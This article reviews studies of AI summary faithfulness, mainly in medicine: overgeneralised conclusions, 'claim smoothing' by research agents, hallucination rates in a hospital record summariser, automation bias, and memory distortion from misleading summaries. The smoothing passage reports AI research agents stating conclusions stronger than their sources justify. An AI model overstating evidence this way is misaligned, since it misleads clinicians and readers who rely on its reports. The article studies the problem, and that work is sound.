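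People exaggerate research too, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared models with human writers. They used expert summaries of the same 100 full articles, published in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The expert summaries and the articles did not differ significantly in how often they contained generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries.

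The odds ratio of 4.85 compares odds, so the models overgeneralised less than 4.85 times as often as the human writers. If 30% of human summaries had a generalised conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would, a little more than twice as many. The human writers were also experts writing for other experts. A university press office, which wants attention for its research, might overgeneralise at least as often as the models.

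The three types of error differ in seriousness. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of one kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Most readers would hardly notice the change. Recommendations could do more harm, but they were much rarer, at least in the older models. With the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a generic in 51 of 200 summaries, the present tense in 41 and a recommendation in five.

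Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader claim was scientifically justified. That is the right choice for measuring faithfulness, but it means the rates in the table don't show how often models give dangerous medical advice.

### Tests with models from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with current models. The closest test is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which examines long research reports that models write from many sources. In the paper, "smoothing" means stating a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

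For each main conclusion in a report, one model searches all the cited documents for supporting evidence. A second model, the skeptic, searches the same documents for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. The system groups the evidence by topic, and a judge model rates the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A rating of 3 or more means the smoothing is material. One report favoured a certain design for image generators. A paper it cited reported that the design had won a comparison by human raters, but the paper's results table showed that the design had lost on another test.

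The skeptic makes the difference here, because a claim-by-claim checker that stops at the first supporting passage never reaches the qualification.

| System | Conclusions with material smoothing, range over four test sets |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

The problem has evidently persisted into 2026. Claude did best in 2025 and OpenAI's models did best here, but these results don't conflict, because combining many sources is a different task from summarising one abstract. The problem may be partly due to limited reading, since Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Singha Roy and colleagues found that engaging with the full documents can reduce smoothing.

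Automatic checkers may share the bias they are supposed to detect. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated scientific conclusions, including generics, higher than laypeople or experts did. A judge model with the same bias would tend to accept a generic such as "The drug improves outcomes", while an expert would ask which patients it helps.

That is a reason for caution about *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), another benchmark of medical summaries. Williams had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarise 200 clinical trials separately for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. Unsupported claims were the most common failure for all three models. Adding retrieval from a database of medical literature raised the faithfulness score by 0.013, a statistically significant but tiny gain. The score came from an entailment model, which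 may not penalise a summary for omitting a restriction stated in the source.

### A summary tool inside the hospital record

A patient's record can contain hundreds of notes, so a tool that summarises it has to select what to read as well as what to write. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated one such tool, Epic IP Insights, in a preprint posted in late August 2026. The tool is part of the patient-record software that a seven-hospital system uses. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the evaluation covered 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters.

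The researchers built a detector that splits each summary into "atomic content units", similar to the claims in FActScore, and checks each one. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on another five, where its judgments matched those of physicians on 96.95% of 295 units. On the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinated.

The 11.79% is therefore the share of units (separate pieces of information) that were flagged, not the share of summaries. Each summary contained about 60 units, so the average summary had about seven flagged units.

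The figure depends heavily on the detector's accuracy. If the tool's real error rate is 12%, a detector that never flagged anything would still agree with physicians on 88% of units, so 97% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The detector and the physicians disagreed on nine of the 295 units. If the detector was equally accurate on the other summaries, the real error rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if all nine were false alarms, to about 15%, if all nine were missed errors. Five summaries are also very few for a test of this kind.

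The tool read an average of only 5.8% of each patient's available notes. For a patient with 500 notes, that is 29. Suppose one of the 471 unread notes mentions a bad reaction to penicillin. The summary could leave out the reaction and still get a perfect claim-level score. If it stated that the notes mention no drug reactions, the statement would be faithful to the 29 notes the tool read but would contradict the full record, so the verdict would depend on which of these the evaluator counts as the source.

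Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so a good selection of 29 might cover most of what a doctor needs. The 5.8% therefore doesn't mean that the tool missed 94% of the relevant information. Only a test for omissions based on the whole record could show how much it missed.

Tools of this kind may also skip most notes by design. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego Health, which used the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The tool read only hospital discharge summaries and physicians' notes from emergency and outpatient visits. It could handle 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 words), including its own output. Current models accept far more text, so a newer tool could read many more notes if its developer were willing to pay for it.

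The tool was also inconsistent. When it summarized the same case twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Two doctors caring for one patient could therefore read different accounts of the case, and an evaluator who checks one summary learns little about the other.

Clinicians gave the tool mixed ratings:

| Clinicians who | Share |
|---|---|
| Found it easy to use | 97.8% |
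| Used it frequently | 46.1% |
| Felt comfortable relying on it with little checking | 45.9% |
| Expected it to make them more efficient | 45.3% |

A hospital that asked only about ease of use would consider the tool a great success. Yesil Science reads the 45.9% of clinicians who were comfortable with little checking as a sign of scepticism. That share is also worryingly high, since the summaries contained about seven flagged units each.

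### Figures from before and after rollout

The hospital evaluation doesn't appear to include an error rate from before the tool's release, so we can't tell whether earlier testing would have predicted the 12%. The best available comparison is research on similar tasks. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency visits, and 42% of the summaries contained a hallucination, 47% omitted something clinically relevant, and 33% had no errors.

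These are shares of summaries, whereas the hospital figure is a share of content units. The detector may count smaller errors, which could explain why it flagged an average of seven units per summary when another test found no errors in a third of summaries. In the GPT-4 study, the average error scored only 0.57 for potential harm on a scale up to 7, and three errors scored 4 or more, the level for possible permanent harm. The hospital's 12% has no similar rating, so it could consist mostly of trivial errors or include many dangerous ones.

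The tasks also differ. GPT-4 had to summarise a single visit, while the hospital tool had to choose a few notes from a much larger record. A test that gives a model the right notes doesn't measure errors in choosing them, just as a benchmark that supplies the document doesn't measure an AI search tool's retrieval errors.

A comparison with human summaries would also help in interpreting the 12%. Researchers compared discharge summaries written by physicians and by models for 100 hospital stays, as reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones*. Reviewers rated the two about equally overall. The models made more omissions and inaccuracies, but the physicians were just as likely to include something the notes didn't support. Some of the physicians' additions may have been true, because a physician can know things about a patient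 that nobody wrote down.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to read each summary and correct it. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied how this worked for 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Residents, doctors in training, received draft summaries written by a physician or a model. They changed a smaller share of the model's drafts, although senior physicians found more errors in those drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's polished output and overlook its mistakes.

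A developer who treats light editing as a sign of quality would have misjudged these drafts. But the senior physicians did notice the errors, so people can catch them, at least when checking is their main task.

Stanford (2026) reports more encouraging results from its own pilot, with safe summaries, rare errors and much less burnout among physicians. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the tool used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a summary, refine it, check it for hallucinations and link each statement to the note it came from. Over ten weeks, eleven senior physicians could use, edit or ignore the drafts. The links probably made the statements easier to check, but they can't help a physician notice a fact that the draft leaves out. The pilot also took place on a single ward, so a rare but serious error might not have come up.

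### How a wrong summary affects memory

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, found that a wrong summary can distort people's memory of an event they witnessed. Reviewers who witnessed an event may therefore fail to correct errors in a summary of it.

They first tested how well models summarise videos, using two 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The clips differ mainly in the road sign, which is a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised both clips five times, producing 20 summaries. They told the models to write at least 300 factual and neutral words with no speculation.

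*AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 19 of the 20 summaries didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, they omitted 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of the summaries added things that weren't in the video. A claim-by-claim check could not have caught the missing collision or the omissions that readers noticed in FABLES.

In the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips. They came back 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary and answered 12 two-choice questions about the video. Some read an accurate summary, and others read a misleading one that gave the wrong road sign. The researchers had introduced this error by combining passages from different model outputs.

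Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. The latter is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the misleading summaries evidently drew people towards the wrong answer. Participants still remembered the rest of the video, since 96.6% knew whether it was day or night. Misleading summaries may most easily distort details that people only half remember.

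The researchers told some participants that a model had written the summary and others that a person had. This made no difference, and neither did people's trust in or familiarity with AI, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). An "AI-generated" label may therefore do little to protect readers.

The two halves of the study concern different errors. The models' most striking error was leaving out the collision, but the memory experiment tested a false detail, so it provides no evidence that people forget a collision when a summary omits it. The 39-point gap may also reflect both help from the accurate summaries and harm from the misleading ones. Some participants may have been unsure what they had seen and simply trusted the text, in which case the summary changed their answers without changing their memories.

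### What carries over to clinicians

The 19 out of 20 figure doesn't apply to patient records. It comes from two similar animations and a single prompt, and models that summarise video badly may summarise text well.

The memory effect could matter for a doctor who examined a patient on Monday and reads a summary on Wednesday before writing the discharge letter. If the summary puts the pain in the wrong leg, the doctor may come to remember it that way. Unlike the participants, who couldn't watch the video again, the doctor can open the original note. But the doctor will do so only if something seems wrong, and a distorted memory makes that less likely.

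The experiment is less relevant to the many clinicians who read summaries of patients they have never met. They have no memories of the patient for a summary to distort, but they also have none to check it against. An earlier set of experiments at MIT is somewhat closer to their situation because participants read text. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* reports that participants who received misleading AI summaries or chats remembered less of the true information they had read and felt less confident about what they did remember.

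Neither set of experiments tested clinicians at work. A hospital could do so in a training exercise by putting known errors, including a few omissions, into some summaries and counting how many its staff miss. That would give the false acceptance rate of human review, which hospitals need to know as much as a detector's.

Waiting for clinicians to report errors is a poor way to monitor an assistant after release. A hospital in Brussels tried one with 28 physicians for a month, then offered it to the whole hospital, where 1,028 people used it over five months. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) reports that feedback declined after the pilot and concludes that hospitals also need automatic monitoring. A drop in complaints after rollout may just mean that people have stopped reporting problems.

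*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool in Taiwan that helps nurses brief the next shift. In early tests, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that wasn't in the record. The developers told it not to introduce new values and required a nurse to check and confirm every note. They still considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so they had the software copy vital signs directly from the record instead of using the model.
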